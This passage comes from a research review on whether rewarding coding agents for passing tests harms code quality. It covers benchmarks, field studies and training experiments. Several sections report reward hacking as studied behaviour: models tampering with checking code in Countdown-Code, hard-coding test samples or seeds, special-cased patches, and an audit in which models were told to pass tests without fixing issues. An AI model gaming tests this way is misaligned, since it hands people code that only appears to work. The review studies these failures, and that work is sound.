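Problems caused by poor design should build up over time, but SWE-Maintain stops after three tasks. The gap in solving the new task grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third. The gap also includes the effects of broken behaviour, so its growth doesn't show that design problems were getting worse, but it shows that the result can depend on whether a study stops after two tasks or three.

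A small harm from each change would be very hard to detect over so few tasks. Suppose the bad design in each agent change lowers the chance of solving every later task by one percentage point. The chance would then be one point lower on the second task and two points lower on the third, and the average drop of 1.5 points is well within SWE-Maintain's interval. If the harm kept growing at that rate, the chance would be 19 points lower by the twentieth task.

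The tasks also give design few chances to affect later work. The median patch in SWE-Maintain changes 17 lines in one file, and only 14 of the 200 later tasks modify behaviour that an earlier task introduced. In the earlier token example, a helper made up for the work of adding it only after two later changes to the same rule. An episode of three tasks can contain at most two such changes, and most episodes probably contain none. In the `xrange` case, the harm appeared only at the third task.

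SlopCodeBench has up to eight stages, and its specifications are designed to test early decisions, but it has no human-written versions of its programs for comparison. A study could combine the strengths of the two benchmarks by having agents complete the later stages on both a person's program and their own. It would also need to separate the effects of design from those of broken behaviour, for example by fixing the code behind any failing tests in both versions before each new stage.

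In all three benchmarks, another agent takes over the code. An agent reads the files afresh each time and doesn't get bored by seven similar branches, so human maintainers might find the same code harder to work with. But an experienced maintainer might also find it easier, by spotting a missing definition that an agent overlooks.

### What happens in real projects

Field studies follow real projects for months, which the benchmarks can't do. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that didn't.

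Their method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in the projects that adopted Cursor with the change in the others over the same period. If complexity rose by 50% in the adopters and by 10% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 1.50/1.10 − 1, or about 36%. This removes fixed differences between projects and trends that affect all of them. It assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor.

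After adoption, complexity rose by an estimated 41.6% and static analysis warnings by 30.3%, and both increases lasted. (In their discussion, He and colleagues give 25.1% for complexity, which doesn't match their results table.) The amount of new code rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Duplication rose by 7%, which could easily be chance.

The complexity figure is a total for the whole codebase, so it rises whenever a project grows, even if the new code is as simple as the old. When He and colleagues controlled more closely for code growth in a second model, the increase in complexity shrank to about 9% and the increase in warnings disappeared. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from writing more code, and the evidence that the code itself is more complex is much weaker. Higher complexity did predict fewer added lines the following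 month, which is consistent with complex code slowing developers down.

A second study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), covers agents that submit whole patches themselves. Complexity rose by 34.9% in projects where such an agent was the first visible AI tool, and by 42.9% in projects that had already used an AI code editor. The second increase is harder to attribute to project growth, because commits in those projects rose by only 3% and added lines fell by 6%, and neither change was statistically significant. However, this group contained only 117 projects.

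*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same projects to see whether it helps to store written instructions for the agent, such as naming rules and coding standards, with the code. In projects that had used no AI editor before, complexity rose by 52.7% without these instructions and by 26.7% with them. Duplication rose by about 15% either way. The earlier analysis had put the rise in duplication at 7.9% for these projects overall, so this estimate seems to depend on details of the method.

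Both the 52.7% and 26.7% figures are uncertain. If the two estimates were independent, a gap this large could arise by chance nearly one time in five. Also, only 3.8% of the projects with instruction files had committed them before the month they adopted an agent. Some teams may have written them because quality was already slipping, which would make the files look less useful than they are. Other teams may have been more careful about everything, including their code.

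Similar problems affect all three field studies. A team may adopt an agent because it is about to build something large, which would add complexity whoever wrote the code. He and colleagues matched projects on their activity over the previous six months and found similar trends before adoption, but teams with similar past activity can have different plans. A configuration file shows that somebody set up Cursor but not how much of the code it wrote. Projects in the comparison group may also have used other AI tools, which would make the effect of Cursor look smaller. The increases in complexity and warnings were larger where the people who set up Cursor also made most of the commits, which is evidence for a real effect.

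The studies share several authors, a statistical method and the software that measured quality, so they aren't independent checks on one another. They also provide little evidence about training, because the researchers didn't know which models most teams used. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warn that the projects with instruction files may simply have had better models.

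## Does training against tests produce narrow solutions?

Apart from poor design, agent-written code can also cause trouble later simply because it never worked beyond the cases in the tests. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because of basic functional errors, and most of the later failures in SWE-Maintain followed code that had already broken something. If rewards for passing tests teach a model to write code that does just enough to pass them, training would do harm even if the code's structure made no difference.

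### Three ways to pass without solving the problem

An agent can tamper with the grader by changing or bypassing the check itself. It can special-case the inputs it knows about instead of solving the general problem. Or it can make a sincere attempt that isn't general enough. These three behaviors produce different kinds of code, though people often call them all "reward hacking".

Suppose that the shop's tests try `parse_price` on only two inputs, " 1,200 " and "950". Both of these versions pass:

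```python
# Special-cased
def parse_price(text):
    if text == " 1,200 ":
        return 1200.0
    return float(text)

# Sincere, but not general enough
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.strip().replace(",", "", 1))
```

The first version crashes on " 1,300 ". The second removes only the first comma, so it fails on "1,200,000". A reward based on these two tests gives both versions the same score as a correct version.

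The first version is worse for a maintainer, who has to work out why one price has its own branch and whether anything depends on it. The second has an ordinary bug, which can be fixed by deleting two characters and a space. Readers can't tell the two apart from test results alone, because both pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore don't count such a result as cheating by itself. They look for code that copies values from the tests or returns fixed answers.

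### Overfitting without any training

An agent can fit its code too closely to a test without further training. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o write patches for 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each model wrote a test for every issue, as many agents do when no test exists yet. Claude's patches passed its own tests on 229 issues, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%.

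When a patch failed the model's own test, the researchers let the model revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. Claude got another 22 patches to pass this way, and 14 of them were wrong. The issues these patches addressed were probably harder, but the result is still a reason for caution about code that passes only after repeated revision against one test.

In one case, the admin pages of the web framework Django displayed JSON data with the wrong kind of quotation marks. The revised patch converts the data to JSON and shows an empty-value placeholder if the conversion fails. The model's test used only `{"foo": "bar"}`, which works. The hidden tests also include a value that JSON can't represent, which should appear on the page instead of the placeholder. Nothing in the patch refers to the model's test input, so this looks like a sincere attempt that wasn't general enough.

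Hiding the test from the model and revealing only whether the patch passed didn't solve the problem. Of the patches that passed after revision, 57% of Claude's and 69% of GPT-4o's were still wrong, so copying values from the test can't be the main cause. When the researchers instead revealed the benchmark's real tests, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke other features. These are minimum error rates, because no hidden tests remained to catch patches that fit only the revealed ones.

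Ahmed and colleagues didn't train either model, so the rates they found can't show what training adds. The rates also can't serve as a baseline for models never rewarded for passing tests, because the developers had already trained both models and may have used such rewards.

### The same training with weak and strong tests

To isolate the effect of weak tests, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one model twice and changed only the tests that decided the reward. Both versions trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open coding model, on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One used the original tests, about 3 per exercise, and the other replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Both used GRPO with groups of eight, no penalty for drifting from the starting model, 400 training steps and the same five random seeds. Zhang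 registered the main analysis in advance, including how much harm the experiment had to rule out (1.5 percentage points).

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model writes it, whereas a grader's random mistakes fall on different programs each time, so much of their effect averages out. If only one correct program and one wrong program pass in a group of eight, both get an advantage of +0.75, and this can happen again whenever the exercise comes up.

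Zhang then tested both versions on 292 exercises that neither had trained on. The model trained with about 105 tests per exercise scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with 3, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin. Zhang scored both models with the larger kind of test suite, so a habit of writing code just good enough for three tests should have produced a larger gap.

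Both versions also beat the starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. Even training on three tests per exercise therefore made the model slightly more likely to write programs that pass a hundred tests, whereas training that produced narrow solutions would have made it less likely to.

The weak tests rewarded wrong code during training. They gave an average reward 8.37 points higher than the strong tests, with no matching gain on new exercises. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite and found that 47.6% were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the exercise didn't allow.

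Training seems to have done so little damage because it mostly selected errors the model already made. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model wasn't learning to exploit gaps in the tests. Zhang also sampled programs from the starting models and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in these programs as in those from the trained models. In the largest group of recurring errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't converged on a single trick. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

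This analysis of causes was exploratory, unlike the main comparison. But when Zhang repeated the experiment on two other small models, a large share of the apparent false positives was again truly wrong (45.4% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 62.8% for Llama 3.2 1B). Runs of 800 steps on these models showed no increase in the rewarded errors, though the test on the Llama model would have missed a four-point rise more than half the time.

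There was one hint of harm. On 47 of the new exercises, where Zhang knew that the original tests accepted wrong programs, the model trained on strong tests did 1.6 points better. With DeepSeek-Coder, the model trained on strong tests did 1.4 points worse, so the difference may well be due to chance.

The experiment is the best causal evidence on this question, but it only tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on answers of at most 640 tokens. It couldn't reliably detect a gap below 1.5 points. An agent that works for dozens of steps in a large repository has many more ways to pass tests without solving the task correctly, and a stronger model may find exploits that a small one never writes. The experiment also compared training on weak tests with training on strong ones, so neither version of the model was trained without tests.

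### Where special-casing does appear

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, found special-casing in a model they had trained for competitive programming, using the fraction of tests passed as the reward. They read 700 rollouts by the trained model, four for each of 175 problems, and found hard-coding or guessing in 60 of them (8.6%). In 56, the model had written the sample inputs and outputs into the program. The programs in the other four printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Of the 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test. The remaining one also contained a correct general algorithm, so it didn't need the hard-coded samples.

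Special-casing therefore barely raised the model's score on the hidden tests when Wu and colleagues evaluated it. During training, a reward for partial success could have reinforced special-casing more. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight passes 1 of 20 tests by hard-coding a sample, and the other seven pass none. Its reward is 0.05 and its advantage is about 0.044. If the training recipe divides by the standard deviation, the advantage becomes 2.65, the same as for the only correct program in a group. With a pass-or-fail reward, the hard-coded program would have received zero.

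Wu and colleagues report that this behaviour appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning, but they give no count for the model before that training, so it is unclear from the 8.6% how much of the behaviour was new.

Khalifa and colleagues compared models before and after training. In their environment, Countdown-Code, the model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining numbers to reach a target. It can edit both its answer and the code that checks it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the checking code. The training reward came mainly from passing the check, but the researchers also recorded whether the model had solved the puzzle.

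They first trained eight open models with reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. Next, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every example that passed the check, as developers often do, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. The models hardly ever cheated right after fine-tuning, but several started to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same training.

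The habit then spread to ordinary programming in a different form. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded test values or fixed answers rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, so almost all of that model's increase came from reinforcement learning. These percentages are approximate because a language model labeled the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

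This looks very different from Zhang's result, probably because a single trick applies to many more tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP exercise is useless on the next, so most tasks do nothing to reinforce it. In Countdown-Code, the same edit to the checking code passes every puzzle, so every puzzle can reinforce it. If that is right, test rewards become dangerous when one shortcut works across many tasks. Finding the visible tests and hard-coding their answers is such a shortcut, unlike forgetting the second comma in a price.

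Cheating was fairly easy to prevent in this environment. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. But they could identify those examples with certainty because arithmetic is easy to check, and a wrong fix in a large software project is much harder to spot.

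### How many training tasks accept wrong patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often tests for real projects let wrong code through. He asked a language model to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. For each task with a passing patch that wasn't simply a copy of the developers' fix, a second model wrote a script to run the patched code on 6 to 12 inputs and compare the results with that fix. These are the shares of tasks for which at least one passing patch behaved differently:

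| Attacker | Different on any input tried | Different on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the developers' fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the developers' fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

An issue often leaves details open, so a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be reasonable. The last column is therefore the safer measure of wrong code. The rate in that column still more than doubles with a stronger attacker, so a test suite that is good enough for training one model may be too weak for training its successor.

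In one passing patch, Django set its secure-connection variables only for the exact file names that appear in the test. But the attackers in this audit had instructions to cheat, and a model in ordinary training mostly tries to solve the task. Rajan therefore also examined three public collections of attempts that had passed their tests. After the same kind of comparison, he had language models judge whether the differences were real mistakes:

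| Collection | Passing patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Developers had used the first two collections for supervised fine-tuning, so models were trained on wrong patches before any reinforcement learning. No person checked the verdicts. A second model also reviewed the SWE-smith patches, and counting every patch that either model marked wrong would put the rate of wrong patches at 10.5%.

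A few of the SWE-smith patches obviously special-case the tests. One skips a comparison for the exact path that the test checks. Another checks for the test's random-number seeds and looks up the answers in a table. Others are incomplete, such as a patch that loads only 400 of the 589 components it should. Of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were partial or broke something else. For the other two, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue.

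All three rates are above the 1.2% of cheating examples that did so much damage in Countdown-Code, but the comparison is misleading because those examples contained tricks that work on every puzzle, whereas many of the wrong fixes in Rajan's collections are mistakes specific to one project. The SWE-smith patch that recognises random seeds is more worrying than the one that loads too few components, because recognising seeds could also work on other tasks.

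Estimates of how many passing solutions are wrong vary widely with the method. *SWE-ABS*, which strengthens a popular benchmark's tests, found that one in five passing AI solutions was wrong. Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%) from leading models on the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark (distinct from Together AI's model of the same name). Another audit tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it checked on that benchmark. The two audits covered different models and runs. Rajan also counted a patch as wrong only if there was a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so his figure is best read as a minimum.

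### Why cheating rates don't measure maintainability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how often AI models cheat in its evaluations when nobody has prompted them to. A language model reads each model's reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. This labeling may miss some cases, so AISI treats the rates as minimums.

These cheating rates are a poor guide to maintainability. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or takes an explicitly forbidden action. An agent can do neither and still paste the price-parsing rule into three functions or write a 240-line function. It can also write a parser that fails on prices with two commas, so a low cheating rate doesn't rule out narrow solutions either.

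### How far better tests can go

Both kinds of narrow solution are less likely to pass when there are more tests. Adding "1,200,000" to the tests for `parse_price` would expose the version that removes only one comma. Special-casing becomes impractical as inputs multiply, because a table of a hundred answers takes more code than the general rule, and an agent can't write the table at all if it never sees the inputs. But the tests have to vary. In SWE-bench Pro V2, which its developers had spent 404 hours repairing, Rajan's attacker passed one task with a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

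Developers may not need to improve every test suite equally. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 exercises accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite. Sampling 16 programs per exercise from the starting model predicted quite well which exercises would produce these programs. Rajan's pipeline confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith collection, and for 290 of them it produced a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

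Writing such tests automatically is error-prone, though. In an earlier part of Rajan's audit, a language model wrote new tests, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own correct fix. Using these tests as a reward without checking them would have penalised correct code. A stricter suite can also discourage refactoring if its tests depend on particular function names, as the pylint test depended on `get_annotation`.

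*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that some overfitting will always remain. Without a complete specification, a test suite only partly defines correct behaviour. Adding tests rules out more wrong programs but can't guarantee that none will pass.

Even a perfect set of test inputs would not solve the separate problem of structure. Each new input can expose programs that get it wrong, but two programs that return the same output for every possible input will always get the same reward, however differently they are structured.

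Thorough tests of the shop's three functions would catch an agent that fixed only one pasted copy of the parsing rule, but three correct copies would still pass every test. A developer could add a check for duplicated source code, but that would make the reward a measure of code quality, which a model can also learn to game.

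## Does reinforcement learning itself change code quality?

Agents often write duplicated and bloated code, but that alone is not evidence that reinforcement learning made their code worse. To test whether it did, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it is trained to pass tests.

Write $Q_0$ for the average quality of a model's code before reinforcement learning, $Q_{\text{tests}}$ for its quality after training on tests alone, and $Q_{\text{both}}$ for its quality after the same training with an added reward for quality. These scores separate harm from a missed improvement:

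$$\text{harm from test rewards} = Q_0 - Q_{\text{tests}}, \qquad \text{missed improvement} = Q_{\text{both}} - Q_{\text{tests}}$$

An experiment that doesn't report $Q_0$ can measure only the missed improvement.

Researchers have rarely measured whether reinforcement learning harms code quality. Kadam's review includes 124 studies that changed a model's training to improve its code. Of these, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also found no study that measures how two well-documented side effects of reinforcement learning, longer answers and exploitation of weak tests, affect code quality. The remaining evidence ranges from controlled experiments on small models to comparisons between commercial releases, in which almost everything changes at once.

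### The same training with and without a quality reward

Robeyns and Aitchison came closest to a controlled test. They trained three small open models with GRPO on 200 Python problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the problems, each of which includes poor starter code for the model to improve. One version of each model was rewarded only for format and correctness, while an automatic quality score made up half of the other version's reward.

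The quality score comes from tools that look for problems in the code and weight them by severity:

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

Here *W* is the weighted number of problems. A low-severity problem adds 1 and a critical one adds 10, so a clean program scores 1 and a program with a single low-severity problem scores 0.5. These are the average scores on held-out problems at the end of training:

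| Model | Quality without the quality reward | Quality with it | Correctness without it | Correctness with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

All three models scored better on this measure when the reward included it, though OLMo also became less accurate. A model could have learned to satisfy the tools without improving its code, so Robeyns and Aitchison asked experts to compare 159 pairs of programs, one by each of the two Qwen versions, without telling them which version wrote which program. The experts preferred the program from the quality-rewarded version in 78.6% of the pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%).

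Training on correctness alone therefore missed an available improvement in quality. It is unclear whether it also lowered quality, because Robeyns and Aitchison give no starting scores in their results table and don't say whether quality rose or fell in the correctness-only versions. They do report that Qwen improved by about 10% with the quality reward. If they measured that from the start of training, Qwen began at roughly 0.78 to 0.80, and training on correctness alone lowered its quality slightly, to 0.766. If they measured it against the correctness-only version, we can't use it to work out Qwen's starting score.

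The quality score also has little to do with abstraction. The maintainability checks cover things like high complexity, unused code, missing documentation and functions with too many arguments, but the published list doesn't include duplication. One of the published examples shows the result. The program has to count how many pairs of numbers in a list are in the wrong order, and both versions of Qwen wrote essentially this, shown here with shorter names:

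```python
for i in range(half):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        if items[i] > items[j]:
            count += 1
for i in range(half, n):
    for j in range(i + 1, n):
        if items[i] > items[j]:
            count += 1
```

A single loop over the whole list would give the same count. The duplicate may come from the starter code, but it remains in both versions. The quality-rewarded version also computes a hash of the data and never uses it.

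The quality-rewarded models wrote shorter programs on average, which may explain part of their higher scores. *W* counts problems per program rather than per line, so a shorter program tends to score higher even if its code is no cleaner.

### What happened to unrewarded speed

Programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in speed, just as they can in maintainability. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied speed in *RLPF* and reported all three scores that a causal test needs. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,413 programming tasks in six languages. Each task comes with a slow but valid baseline program and a fast one written by an expert.

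One version of the model got a reward only for correct programs. The version trained with the full reward, which gives the method its name, earned more for faster correct programs and a little for failed programs that got further before failing. The researchers then tested the original model and both trained versions on 306 new tasks. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Training | Correct programs | Faster than the baseline | Not faster | Share of correct programs not faster |
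|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 25 | 9 | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 56 | 36.6% |
| RLPF | 167 | 142 | 25 | 15.0% |

Training with the full reward produced slightly more correct programs than training on correctness alone, and far fewer of them were slow. Partial credit for failed programs isn't the main reason fewer were slow. When Jing and colleagues removed it and kept the reward for speed, 21.5% of the correct programs were slow, compared with 36.6% after training on correctness alone. They did only one training run for each reward, though, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

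The evidence of harm is much weaker. The share of slow programs rose from 26.5% to 36.6% when the model trained on correctness alone, but the 26.5% is based on only 34 programs. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four.

The trained model also solved many more tasks, and the new ones were probably harder. If it solved the original 34 exactly as before, with nine slow programs, then 47 of the other 119 correct programs, or 39%, would be slow. The overall share of slow programs would rise even though the model had not become worse at anything. The rise in rejections for quality in METR's study could have the same explanation.

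Training on correctness alone also nearly quadrupled the number of programs that were both correct and faster than the baseline, from 25 to 97. The trained model is therefore much better than the original for someone who just wants a fast program that works.

A second comparison also shows that training only on correctness can miss a large improvement, in this case in speed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems. After standard training on correctness, 13.7% of its attempts were correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions. With speed in the reward, 30.9% did, and overall correctness stayed about the same. Part of this gain comes from better measurement, because the researchers also added larger tests that took longer to run. When they added running time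 to the reward but kept the original tests, the score rose by only 0.6 points. Most of the original tests finished in under a tenth of a second, too quickly to separate fast programs from slow ones reliably.

The lack of a reward for speed therefore only partly explains slow code. A reward also has to measure the intended quality accurately enough for the model to learn from it, and maintainability is harder to measure than running time.

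### Which unrewarded qualities improve anyway

Reinforcement learning on correctness alone can make coding agents better at checking code, a skill the reward doesn't measure. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), an agent trained this way rejected 78% of wrong solutions, up from 70% for the base model, and accepted 74% of correct ones, up from 68%. In matched runs from the same fine-tuned model, adding an explicit reward for checking raised a score called verifier precision from 28.5% to 38.4%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

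Checking improved even though it wasn't rewarded directly, probably because an agent that notices its mistakes can fix them before it submits. Its patches then pass more often, so training reinforces checking.

Training on correctness can also make a model's work harder for people to follow. In an early example, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on grade-school maths problems and found that optimising only for correct final answers could make the written solutions less legible. A clear explanation helps readers, but it doesn't increase the reward if the final answer is already right.

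On short tasks, abstraction is more like legibility than like checking, because a helper such as `parse_price` mainly benefits the next programmer. On long tasks it becomes more like checking, because the agent has to build on its own code and so benefits from the abstraction too. The maths result makes it more plausible that rewarding agents for passing tests harms code quality, but it concerns written explanations, which people read very differently from a codebase.

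### What developers saw during training

Reports from training runs are less controlled than these experiments, but they describe much larger models and real coding agents. While monitoring Composer 2's training for unexpected behaviour, Cursor found that the model at one point started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. It also sometimes stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal.

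This is the most direct published evidence that reinforcement learning changed how a coding agent's code looks. Earlier and later versions from a single run share a starting model, pretraining and tools, so none of these can explain the change. But Cursor gives no counts, and besides tests, the training penalized effort and rewarded coding style and communication.

The effort penalty may have caused the comments. It weights thinking tokens and tool-call tokens separately, and a comment written into a file is part of a tool call. If a thinking token counted as 1 and a tool-call token as 0.5, moving 600 tokens of reasoning into comments would lower the model's measured effort by 300 without reducing how much it thinks. If this happened, the comments resulted from directed pressure, but the pressure came from the penalty rather than the tests.

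The shift to the terminal looks more like the narrowing that Zhao and colleagues saw in maths, where one answer format became dominant. An agent can search, read and edit files with terminal commands, so it could stop using its other tools and still finish many tasks. Once terminal use became common in successful rollouts, training would have made it even more common.

Neither behaviour is much evidence of how abstract the code is. Developers can easily spot long comments, but they could miss a slow fall in the number of helper functions unless somebody counts them.

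Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the preview model scored 11% higher on SWE-bench Pro than its predecessor, SWE-1.5, but also showed "overthinking and excessive self-verification". Cognition gives this as an example of how reinforcement learning can affect the experience of using a model in ways that benchmarks don't capture. Excessive checking wastes the user's time and money, but it doesn't necessarily make the code worse.

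### More reinforcement learning on Kimi K3

Cognition later trained the open model Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning to make SWE-2. The score on FrontierCode 1.1, a benchmark that uses maintainers' criteria and includes code quality, rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. Kimi K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding more.

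For each rollout, the reward was

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where *S* is 1 if the rollout succeeded and 0 if it didn't, *C* is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the size of the penalty at each level of reasoning effort. The formula has no separate term for code quality. Quality could still enter through *S*, depending on what Cognition's verifiers check. Cognition says it used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make the verifiers stricter, and it also gave some tasks extra instructions for the model to follow.

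If success meant only passing tests, this reward would be a pass-or-fail score minus a penalty for effort, which is almost exactly the kind of reward that should favour pasted code. If the strong version of the argument were right, maintainers should then like the resulting patches less. The higher FrontierCode score is evidence against a large decline of that kind.

The gain on FrontierCode doesn't show that SWE-2's code became better designed, though, because much of it may come from more patches that work. A patch has to work before it can score on FrontierCode, and SWE-2 improved by similar amounts on other benchmarks, gaining 4.5 points on DeepSWE 1.1 and 4.5 and 5.8 points on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

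A rise in the share of patches that work could hide a small decline in quality. As a simplified example, if 68% of Kimi K3's patches work and 65% of those also meet the quality criteria, its score is 44.2%. If training raises the share that work to 80%, the score would rise to 50.0% even if the share of those that meet the quality criteria fell to 62.5%. Separate results for the two kinds of criteria would show whether quality had declined.

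At its medium setting, Cognition's SWE-2 made its first edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for the company's previous model, SWE-1.7, and it still scored higher on FrontierCode 1.1. Less exploration might lead to more duplicated code, because agents find existing helpers by exploring the project. Cognition attributes SWE-2's higher score with fewer steps to better judgment about which files matter. But SWE-2 also started from a much larger model, which could make up for some harm from the penalty for effort in training.

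### Successive releases

Comparisons between releases provide the weakest evidence about reinforcement learning, although they cover the models people actually use. Orlanski and colleagues tested several generations from the same companies on SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Higher erosion and verbosity are worse:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages with every test passed |
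|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.7% |

OpenAI's later models did much better on both quality measures, while Anthropic's and Kimi's did slightly worse. OpenAI's improvement is too large to be chance. Erosion fell by 0.24 from GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, and the standard error of the difference between two models' erosion scores is about 0.045 if we treat each of the 36 problems as one observation. The rise of 0.06 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 is only a little larger than the standard error, so it could easily be chance.

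OpenAI's results would be hard to explain if more reinforcement learning always made agents' code more eroded, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Nobody outside these companies knows how much the training changed between releases or what the rewards were. A new release can also differ in its pretraining data, size and fine-tuning examples. Erosion would fall by 0.24 if test rewards alone lowered it by that much, but also if test rewards raised it by 0.05 and better pretraining data lowered it by 0.29.

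Pretraining and reinforcement learning also interact. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by brief fine-tuning and identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. The same reinforcement learning could therefore affect two releases differently.

Newer models also often ran in newer coding tools, because Orlanski and colleagues generally used the earliest version of each tool that was compatible with the model. The tools' built-in instructions may affect coding style. OpenAI's biggest improvement also came between GPT 5.3 Codex, which belongs to a line of models specialised for coding, and GPT 5.4, which does not.

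Of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested, 13 had erosion scores between 0.64 and 0.76, about twice the average for human projects. Random drift doesn't easily explain such similar scores across models from different companies. The scores could come from similar rewards for passing tests, which would fit the case against those rewards. They could also come from the benchmark, since every agent had to build a program from scratch with a prompt that asked only for a working solution.

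Other comparisons of releases have the same problem. Kadam cites an industry analysis by Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, in which a newer model passed more tests but its code had more severe bugs. By contrast, in Kadam's own comparison of thirteen models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code.

Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 make a somewhat fairer comparison, because Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. On SlopCodeBench, both have an erosion score of 0.72, and verbosity is 0.45 for Composer 2 and 0.44 for Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 passed all the new tests in 16.3% of stages, compared with 9.7% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's training therefore seems to have made the agent more capable without making its programs more eroded.

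Even these two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning. Cursor gave Composer 2 extra pretraining on code, and the released Kimi K2.5 had its own post-training. Orlanski and colleagues also ran the models in different tools and with different reasoning settings. Most importantly, Cursor rewarded coding style, so the rewards for correctness and low effort could have made the code worse while the style reward improved it by about the same amount.

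## What happens when the reward includes code quality

Adding maintainability to the reward is difficult because its benefits appear during later changes to the code, and the training system has to compute the reward before then. Developers have therefore tried substitutes, such as warnings from static-analysis tools, scores from a judging model and users' reactions. Another option is to have a reviewer estimate how useful the work will be later.

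### Rewarding clean analysis reports

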